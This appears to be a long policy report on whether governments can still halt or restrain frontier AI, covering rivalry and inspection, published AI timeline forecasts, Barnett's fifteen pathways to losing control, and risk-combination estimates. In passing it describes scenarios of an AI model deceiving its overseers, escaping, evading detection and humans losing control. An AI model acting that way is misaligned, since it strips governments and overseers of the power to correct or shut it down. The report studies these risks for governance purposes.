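A government willing to accept the damage a shutdown would do at home still has to consider its rivals. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir argues that rivalry defeats even a modest proposal, in which the few countries able to build the most capable systems would slow down together once those systems passed agreed danger levels. He argues that Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead. Each would have to give up an advantage while suspecting the other of cheating.

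A simple calculation shows how cost, danger and trust interact. Let R be the benefit to a country if both sides stop, C the cost of stopping, L the further loss if it stops and its rival carries on, and p the probability that the rival really stops. Compared with both carrying on, stopping is worthwhile when

p > (C + L) / (R + L)

With R = 10, C = 1 and L = 5, the country should stop if it thinks the chance p that its rival will also stop is above 40 per cent. If dependence on AI raises C to 3, the threshold rises to 53 per cent. If C stays at 1 but officials think the danger is half as great, so that R is 5, the threshold is 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores what a country might gain by carrying on while its rival stops, which would raise the threshold further. Inspection helps by raising p.

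Inspection would have to be intrusive. Each country would have to prove to its rivals that it was hiding no chips, even at military sites. Barnett suggests that governments might also interview scientists regularly about their work to check compliance with the limits on research.

Although the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, they agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept comparable measures for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

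Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for agreeing on red lines and keeping crisis channels open, but not for enforcement, because inspectors can examine the machines that enrich uranium but cannot examine an AI model in the same way. This is true of model weights but less so of frontier training, which is much harder to hide. Amir also cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones within a year of tighter American controls. But Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, which suggests that the controls still matter.

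A more serious difference is that a small amount of cheating could defeat an AI halt, but not START. START left both countries with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. Under a halt, a single hidden project could produce the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. Nuclear inspectors also had little effect on ordinary business, whereas AI inspectors would work in data centres that banks and hospitals use.

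Amir would settle for rules that each country has its own reasons to follow, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and keeping a direct line between the major powers. The direct line is useful to both sides, but the rule on lethal force may be less stable than he thinks. He observes that AI is cutting the time for crisis decisions from hours to minutes, and a commander who expects the enemy's machines to fire first will be tempted to stop waiting for human authorisation. Neither rule would stop anyone from training a more capable model.

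An agreement to restrain AI may become harder to reach over time. The United States and China currently lead in AI and world politics, so a deal between them could bring in most of their allies. Barnett warns that such a deal would achieve less if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries aligned with either power. A war between the two would make negotiation almost impossible and give both a reason to speed up AI development. Barnett is less worried about enforcement, because leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be willing to act against a country that cheated.

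### What a halt would leave running

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, so people could keep using them. Much of the expected resistance to stopping AI is based on the assumption that they would lose access. Under a halt that left existing models running, the Pentagon would have kept Claude, and the contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement would not have mattered. Barnett recommends leaving existing services running partly because this makes a halt politically easier.

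This is a good answer to the fear of losing services, but it does not help investors. They have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and share prices would probably fall as soon as a halt looked likely. Some of the construction would still be useful, because firms that have barely begun to use AI would need computing power to run existing models. A halt might therefore cost less than the 0.6 per cent of GDP in Furman's simulation. A halt in 2030, after several trillion dollars more of investment, could cost much more.

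Keeping the services running also depends on trust between rivals. If the United States and China did not trust the methods for telling training from inference, they could give each other full access to what the chips were running. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but the public would then lose the services.

The argument also doesn't apply when the dangerous system is already in use. A government that discovered a serious flaw in a model running in its hospitals and armed forces would face the full disruption of withdrawing it. That potential disruption could keep growing even during a halt, because firms would go on building their work around existing models. Governments could limit it by keeping staff who can still do essential work without AI, and by periodically testing whether they can.

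## What estimates of the remaining time have been published, and how have they fared?

Most published estimates of how long governments have left are forecasts of when AI will be able to do a certain kind of work. Many of those forecasts predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Forecasters rarely work out whether a government could still stop the AI on the date they give, which is a separate problem.

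### Eighteen months to act

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, warning that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast".

Anthropic pointed to test scores. The best result on SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems, had risen from 2 to 49 per cent in a year. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best result had risen from 39 to 77 per cent in ten months, compared with 81 per cent for human experts. Anthropic had also said a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It did not explain in the statement how these figures lead to eighteen months rather than twelve or thirty.

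When the period ended in April 2026, California had a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York had passed a similar law that had not yet taken effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The EU duties are also vague. Just Security notes that developers must reduce cybersecurity risks, but that each company decides by how much. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

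Anthropic had expected some of this, so it proposed state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow. Its requests were also modest, mainly published safety policies and some way to verify them, and the states delivered part of this on time. By June 2026 the company wanted more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient", and Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

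Two days after that report, and six weeks past Anthropic's deadline, the US government sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline, using more power over a frontier model than it ever had before. Anthropic's deadline was for acting before serious harm occurred, so the letter doesn't refute it. But the deadline is a poor guide to when governments will lose the ability to act at all.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

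The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company's AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The dates came from extending trends in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and from estimates of how much AI would speed up its own development.

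In the story, a small committee of officials and company leaders has to decide in October 2027 whether to keep using a model that they suspect of deceiving them. In one ending they slow down and keep control, and in the other they carry on for fear of China and lose control. So even on this very fast schedule, the government can still stop the project at that point, though it may not be willing to.

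The scenario has had an unusually thorough follow-up because its authors keep publishing new forecasts, which use several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI.

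| Published | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | During 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| February 2026 | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress kept to the pace of 2025 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
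| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all authors of the update) |

The February row comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 per cent, using more data. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

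The estimates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons, including new measurements showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed. A more subjective reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 per cent reliability, and he cut this to one year.

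By August the group had become uneasy about the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length is enough. They began to rely more on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. They applied several methods to the new figure and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher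 from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

This claim calls for caution for two reasons. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own model put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4 per cent. The group is still trying to explain the miss and calls that analysis highly preliminary. The update also depends mostly on one report about one company. Anthropic had METR redact the report heavily, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Still, the claim is specific and the date is near, so it will be easy to judge.

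The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is sensible for a forecast of technology, but it means the date applies only if governments don't use their power to restrain autonomous systems. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make little sense if they thought governments had already lost that power.

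Other scenario work gives no date. *The closing window for AI governance*, which draws on a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, calls the window for shaping AI "rapidly narrowing". Because CFG attaches no date or probability to this narrowing, nobody can judge whether the claim is right. The paper also contrasts the more than three years the EU needed to pass the AI Act with a technology that changes within months. The contrast is fair for legislation, but not for an emergency order like the one in June. CFG also suspects that real international cooperation may become possible only after a serious incident.

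### Extending the trend in task length

Many of these dates are based on METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

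From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, lowered the estimate for the period since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks.

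A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 27 hours, the horizon has to grow 6.2-fold, which is 2.6 doublings:

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6, and 2.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 9.5 months

If the trend holds, then, a public model should be able to complete about half of month-long software tasks by September 2027.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the September date by about four months either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks,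 a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses 228 tasks and 26 models to show that tasks that take a person two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Beyond half an hour, difficulty for AI rises much more steadily with the time a person needs, which makes extrapolating from current time horizons somewhat more reliable.

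The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be above 15. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR measured it on different tasks. A doubling time calculated from the 12-hour and 27-hour figures would be about eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate, so figures from different sets of tasks shouldn't be combined this way. The 12-hour figure was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

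### Clean tasks and messy ones

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the answers. In its November tests METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

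Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, about 9 minutes.

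The gap is real, but the 80 per cent standard exaggerates it. Some of the tasks that researchers give an AI are probably impossible as described, and a few of those are enough to keep any model below 80 per cent. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. That suggests a horizon of around three hours at a 50 per cent standard.

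Starting from three hours instead of 27 pushes the date back by about a year, and a slower doubling time pushes it back further:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| 27 hours | 4.3 months | 11.3 | October 2027 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 18.4 | June 2028 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's own work) | 3.6 months | 20.9 | August 2028 |
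| 3 hours | 7 months | 40.6 | April 2030 |

Slower growth in computing power could also delay these milestones. Whitfill and colleagues calculated in 2025 that AI would manage one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's spending followed the company's own projections. But those projections have computing power growing at close to its old rate until about 2028, so the slowdown would barely delay a milestone reached in 2027. These dates change quickly, since simply extending the trend in 2025 gave 2029 for one-month tasks and the latest figures give 2027.

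### Why a time horizon doesn't measure state power

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often take it to mean that a model can act alone for 27 hours. A model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's job, because the people METR times are closer to new hires who don't know the project.

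None of the tests involves a government, and in METR's tasks nobody tries to cut the model off, revoke its credentials or find the server it runs on. The horizon is also the same whether the weights are in one company's data centre or on ten thousand laptops, though this largely determines whether a government can shut the model down. If Anthropic had a model with a one-month horizon in September 2027 and kept the weights to itself, an order like that of June 2026 could still take it offline within hours.

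A longer time horizon makes some of the conditions for a shutdown harder to meet. A model that can carry out a month's hacking could establish itself in more places before anyone noticed, and one that can do a month's research could help a small project get by with fewer chips. To estimate when governments would lose the ability to shut such systems down, a forecaster would also need to know how long detection takes and who has copies, which METR doesn't measure.

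### What researchers expect and what OpenAI plans

Surveys rely on judgement rather than measured trends. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly expected AI to progress from assistant to independent developer, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical that progress would then become explosive.

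The 25 interviewees are not a representative sample of the field, because they were chosen for their prominence and many work for companies that want to build the technology in question. A more useful finding than their dates is that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable coding and research systems increasingly for internal use. A regulator that monitors public releases would then know less and less about the most capable systems, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

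In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but the company has published figures that give some idea of what the intern can do. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

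AI still seems considerably short of fully automating AI research. Based on observations from September, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models of the autumn, was unlikely to be able to do so, though METR was uncertain about the model. March 2028 is 15 months away, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a stronger milestone before then, in 2027.

A target also differs from a forecast in that OpenAI can spend money to meet it, or abandon it. In principle, a government can also help OpenAI meet the target or prevent it from doing so. The draft SAFE AI Act would probably let American regulators forbid fully automated AI research, and if Congress passed it in time, whether OpenAI met its March 2028 target would depend on a licensing decision.

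### Minutes to midnight

IMD, a Swiss business school, introduced an AI Safety Clock in October 2024, modelled on the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock. Midnight represents the arrival of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD moved it to 26 minutes that December, to 24 in February 2025 and to 20 in September 2025.

IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) lists the factors that determine the clock's setting: how sophisticated and autonomous AI is, how closely it is connected to physical infrastructure such as power grids, and how well governments regulate it. The veto of California's SB 1047 moved the hand forward, and the EU's AI Act moved it back. The clock is better than most of the forecasts in this respect, since it accounts for how government action changes the outcome.

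But a minute on the clock doesn't stand for any amount of time, and IMD gives no formula that would let someone else arrive at the same setting. IMD's experts move the hand forwards or backwards according to how worried they are, so the clock can't be right or wrong about when anything will happen. The hand moved nine minutes in its first eleven months, and at that rate it would reach midnight in the autumn of 2027. That date agrees with several of the serious forecasts only by coincidence.

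### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts specific enough to score have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Events they predicted in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

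This is a reason not to dismiss a date such as 2027 just because it sounds early. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Todd's score covers a single period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who all misjudged the same surge effectively made one shared error.

An older forecast shows why a good record on capabilities may not help with the question of control. *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* reviews eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was about who would have AI. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade, but they have stayed within months of the frontier. For a government that wants to withdraw a model, this matters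 more than almost anything else in the essay.

### From what AI can do to what governments can't

In the summary of their 2025 paper on a "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah and colleagues cite *AI 2027* for the claim that companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They then warn that the window for effective intervention may close "within just a few years". The summary doesn't connect the forecast about models to the warning about what states can do, and the chips that the pause button would control will still be in large buildings in 2028.

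The connection may well exist, but it would need an argument, and a different one for each estimate.

| Estimate | What it dates | What it would need to say about governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's eighteen months | When rules should be in place | Which powers are lost if the rules come late |
| *AI 2027* and its updates | When AI can do AI research | Whether officials would know, and would choose to stop it |
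| METR's trend | When AI can complete month-long software tasks | Who holds the weights, and how fast anyone can respond |
| OpenAI's target | When the company wants an automated researcher | Whether a regulator could refuse permission |
| IMD's clock | Nothing on a calendar | What a minute stands for |

If Lifland and colleagues are right and a company had a superhuman AI researcher in the summer of 2027, the government's legal powers, the location of the data centres and the number of copies of the model would be the same that day as the day before. The government would lose control later, when thieves copied the weights, the system escaped, a rival published something equivalent, or officials decided that falling behind was too dangerous. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the weights, but they don't say how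 long that would take.

The calculation of when 16 unmonitored chips could train a dangerous model comes closer to estimating when governments will lose the power to restrain AI, because it links AI progress to what inspectors can see. But it covers only one way governments could lose that power, and its estimates range from less than a year to nine years. Barnett, who has listed more of these ways than anyone else, declines to give a date.

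## How can separate risks be combined into one estimate?

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to halt AI development and sorts them into four groups. Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
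| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of autonomous models | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; changes in world politics | Company influence; refusal of inspection; weak deterrence |

All five entries in the first column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy but cannot take back. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to describe models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

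### How one failure leads to another

Barnett also uses a grid to show which of the fifteen pathways could directly cause another or make its effects worse. It marks 47 of the 210 possible links, 16 of them as direct causes. The development of a catastrophically dangerous model has eight possible direct causes, more than any other pathway.

For the row on untracked chips, suppose smugglers have hidden chips in many small clusters, none of which could train a dangerous model alone. Distributed training would let the clusters work together, and algorithmic progress would reduce the computation they need. These effects multiply, so a hidden project with ten times as many usable chips and methods ten times as efficient could do what would previously have taken 100 times its original computing power.

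If the project succeeds, someone could release the model. A model that can do AI research would also make any restrictions on human researchers less effective, which would speed up algorithmic progress and make the next dangerous model easier to train.

### From the map to a number

Barnett doesn't attach probabilities to the grid. The simplest way to do so is to give each group a constant yearly rate at which it closes the window of control. If the groups are independent and any one of them is enough, the probability that the window is still open after t years is

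P(open) = exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) × t)

Suppose the rates are 5 per cent a year for hardware, 10 for training limits, 10 for dangerous models and 5 for politics. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They add up to 30 per cent a year, which gives the window an even chance of closing within 2.3 years (the median, ln(2)/0.30).

Suppose all four groups share one cause, so that the smaller risks never close the window before the largest one does. Then only the largest rate counts, and the median rises to 6.9 years.

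| Assumption | Combined rate per year | Median | Chance of still being open after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent groups | 30% | 2.3 years | 22% |
| Partly shared cause | 15% | 4.6 years | 47% |
| One shared cause | 10% | 6.9 years | 61% |

In the middle row, one event with a rate of 5 per cent a year closes the window in all four ways at once. A war between the United States and China might come close to this. Training limits and dangerous models each have an additional, separate risk of 5 per cent a year. Each group's total rate is the same in all three rows, so the threefold difference in the median comes entirely from how the risks are connected.

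The formula also assumes that a single failure is enough to close the window, which the example of the hidden chips contradicts. For two permanent, independent failures, each with a rate of 10 per cent a year, the median time until the window closes is 3.5 years if either failure is enough and 12.3 years if both are needed. Engineers represent this difference in fault trees, diagrams that join failures with "and" and "or".

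Most existing models of AI risk assume that risks are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this assumption as rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But estimating the connections between risks takes a lot of work. Barnett's fifteen pathways form 105 pairs, while the four groups form only six, so it makes sense to start with the groups.

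*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also rejects simply adding separate failure probabilities. One alternative it describes is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Another is a copula, a mathematical function that describes how strongly risks vary together but not which causes which.

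A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but Barnett's grid has several. For instance, untracked chips make states more likely to refuse inspection, and refusal makes untracked chips a worse problem. A modeller could break the loop by treating each year separately, so that this year's refusals affect next year's chip count, but someone would then have to guess many more numbers.

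Any list of risks may also be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only some scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. If Barnett has missed an independent pathway, the true median is shorter than the one the formula gives.

### Failures that governments could repair

The formula treats every failure as permanent. That is reasonable for the release of a dangerous model, but a state that refuses to admit inspectors might let them in under its next government. A reversible pathway therefore needs a repair rate as well as a failure rate. If a safeguard fails at rate r and governments restore it at rate m, then in the long run it works a fraction m/(r + m) of the time. If r is 10 per cent a year, the safeguard works 83 per cent of the time when repairs take two years on average, and half the time when they take ten.

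An irreversible failure could happen before the repair is finished. If dangerous models appear at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that one appears first is 17 per cent when repairs average two years and 50 per cent when they average ten. A pathway that Barnett rates as reversible can therefore still lead to a permanent loss of control.

Barnett's ratings don't measure how long repairs would take, which could vary a lot within one pathway. Governments with enough political support might recover chips from a few secret facilities, but Barnett thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Repairs that require a treaty could be especially slow. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that governments made past weapons treaties after the weapons had been used, and could learn from that use. It conjectures that less time will pass between credible evidence of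 a dangerous AI capability and its deployment than those treaties took to develop.

### A different answer for each target

Barnett's map is mainly about halting the development of new models. Hidden chips and better training methods hardly matter if a government wants to withdraw a service that one company hosts. If only the political group of risks counted, at its invented rate of 5 per cent a year, the median time until the government lost that ability would be 13.9 years, though possible theft of the weights would shorten it. No rate is needed for a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, because governments can no longer withdraw it.

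Even for one target, "open" and "closed" are a simplification. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and several of Barnett's pathways would only make restrictions more expensive or intrusive. A fuller model would estimate how expensive and intrusive intervention would be each year and compare that with what the government was willing to accept.

### Acting before the point of no return

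Barnett argues that governments cannot rely on seeing a point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. A model's abilities are also unknown before it is trained. Barnett recommends acting early to preserve the option of restraint, because clearer signals may come too late.

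A threshold we can't see might be decades away or already behind us, so its invisibility alone doesn't justify hurrying. The argument for hurrying also depends on some losses being irreversible and on early measures imposing little burden. Barnett's recommendations are fairly modest, and none of them would halt AI development. They include tracking chips, keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and exchanging the locations of large data centres with rivals.

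A rough test is to compare the cost of acting a year earlier, c, with the expected loss from waiting. Let q be the probability that governments will really need to restrain AI, h the chance that the window closes during the year, and L the loss if they need to act and cannot. If the measures would keep the window open, acting now is worthwhile when

c < q × h × L

Suppose q is 5 per cent. With four independent groups, h is 26 per cent, so governments should be willing to spend up to 1.3 per cent of L. With one shared cause, h is 9.5 per cent and the limit is about 0.5 per cent of L. If L is catastrophic, chip tracking probably costs less than the limit in both cases. An immediate halt would cost much more, so the case for it depends far more on whether the danger is real.

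### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early is difficult mainly because governments know least at that stage. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

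Economic models give some support to caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. The opposing argument is that regulators learn about many harms only by seeing a technology in use, so delaying adoption also delays that knowledge. This is a good argument for chatbots that a company can withdraw, but a poor one for releasing the weights of a model that might be catastrophically dangerous.

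Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. The June order against Fable 5 may have been a response to one, but officials lifted it within weeks. A mistaken halt could do more lasting damage. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian regimes an advantage or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. In Barnett's terms, a backlash would make it politically harder to act against a real danger later, so clumsy early action could itself help to end the period in which governments can intervene. The essay nevertheless favours trying hard to put governments in a position to restrain AI.

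Governments can partly avoid the dilemma by building the power to act before deciding whether to use it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not be ready to act when it comes. They reject strict precautionary rules, which could push development into countries with less oversight. They also reject the "permissionless innovation" favored by the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who would leave the matter to the market.

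Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and government testing staff, but less so for Barnett's proposal to restrict sales of chips to small buyers. Governments can also misuse a power they acquired as a precaution, so the legal limits on an emergency order matter as much as the ability to issue one.

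Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Chip registers and temporary orders fit this advice well. Keeping chips in a few huge data centres fits it less well, because Collingridge thought systems made of many small units were more flexible than systems that depend on a few large, expensive ones.

### What governments would have to measure

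To replace the invented rates with real ones, governments would need repeated measurements of each group, made in the same way each time:

- **Hardware:** how many chips are missing from official records, and in clusters of what size. Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China is too uncertain to reveal a trend.
- **Training limits:** how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, both in one data centre and across scattered sites.
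- **Dangerous models:** how soon open-weight models match the best private ones on dangerous tasks, and how long companies take to notice an agent that has escaped.
- **Politics:** how long a ministry or hospital needs to withdraw a model in a drill.

These figures would show how each group was changing but not how the groups were connected. To estimate those connections, researchers would have to ask experts conditional questions, such as how likely a hidden project is to train a dangerous model if governments can find 99 per cent of chips, and how likely if they can find only 90 per cent. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their answers. A computer can draw values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Because experts are scarce,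 researchers have also tried using language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system the researchers are assessing.

No one could fully check the combined estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers usually test a risk model against past events, but these catastrophes have not happened, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Researchers could still test parts of the model, for instance by predicting how many missing chips the next audit will find. They could also vary each input to see which ones affect the estimate most. In the invented example, doubling the hardware rate shortens the median from 2.3 to 2.0 years if the groups are independent, and makes no difference if they share one cause. Better evidence about how the risks are connected would therefore improve that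 estimate more than a better chip count.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions, since models that give different estimates of a risk may still point to the same measures as the most effective ways to reduce it. A government deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on chip inspectors or shutdown drills could use that shared result even if the models' estimates of when it would lose the ability to shut down or restrain autonomous systems were years apart.

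## Is government power over AI growing instead of shrinking?

Barnett's map lists only ways for governments to lose power over AI, but some events in 2026 increased that power. In May the US government had no formal say over when a company released a frontier model, but by July it was approving a release date.

### Licensing without a statute

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before sharing it with other partners. The order called this voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. *The Trump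 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one.

Writers with quite different politics agree that companies now need government permission to release a frontier model. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this an involuntary preapproval regime, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reaches a similar conclusion. If they are right, the lack of a federal law matters less than it seems. Washington went from a voluntary scheme to approving an individual model in 36 days without one. Each company that complies makes it harder for the next one to refuse. The newsletter Nonzero observes that Anthropic implicitly accepted the president's authority to get Fable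 5 back, and that OpenAI then accepted its own delay without protest.
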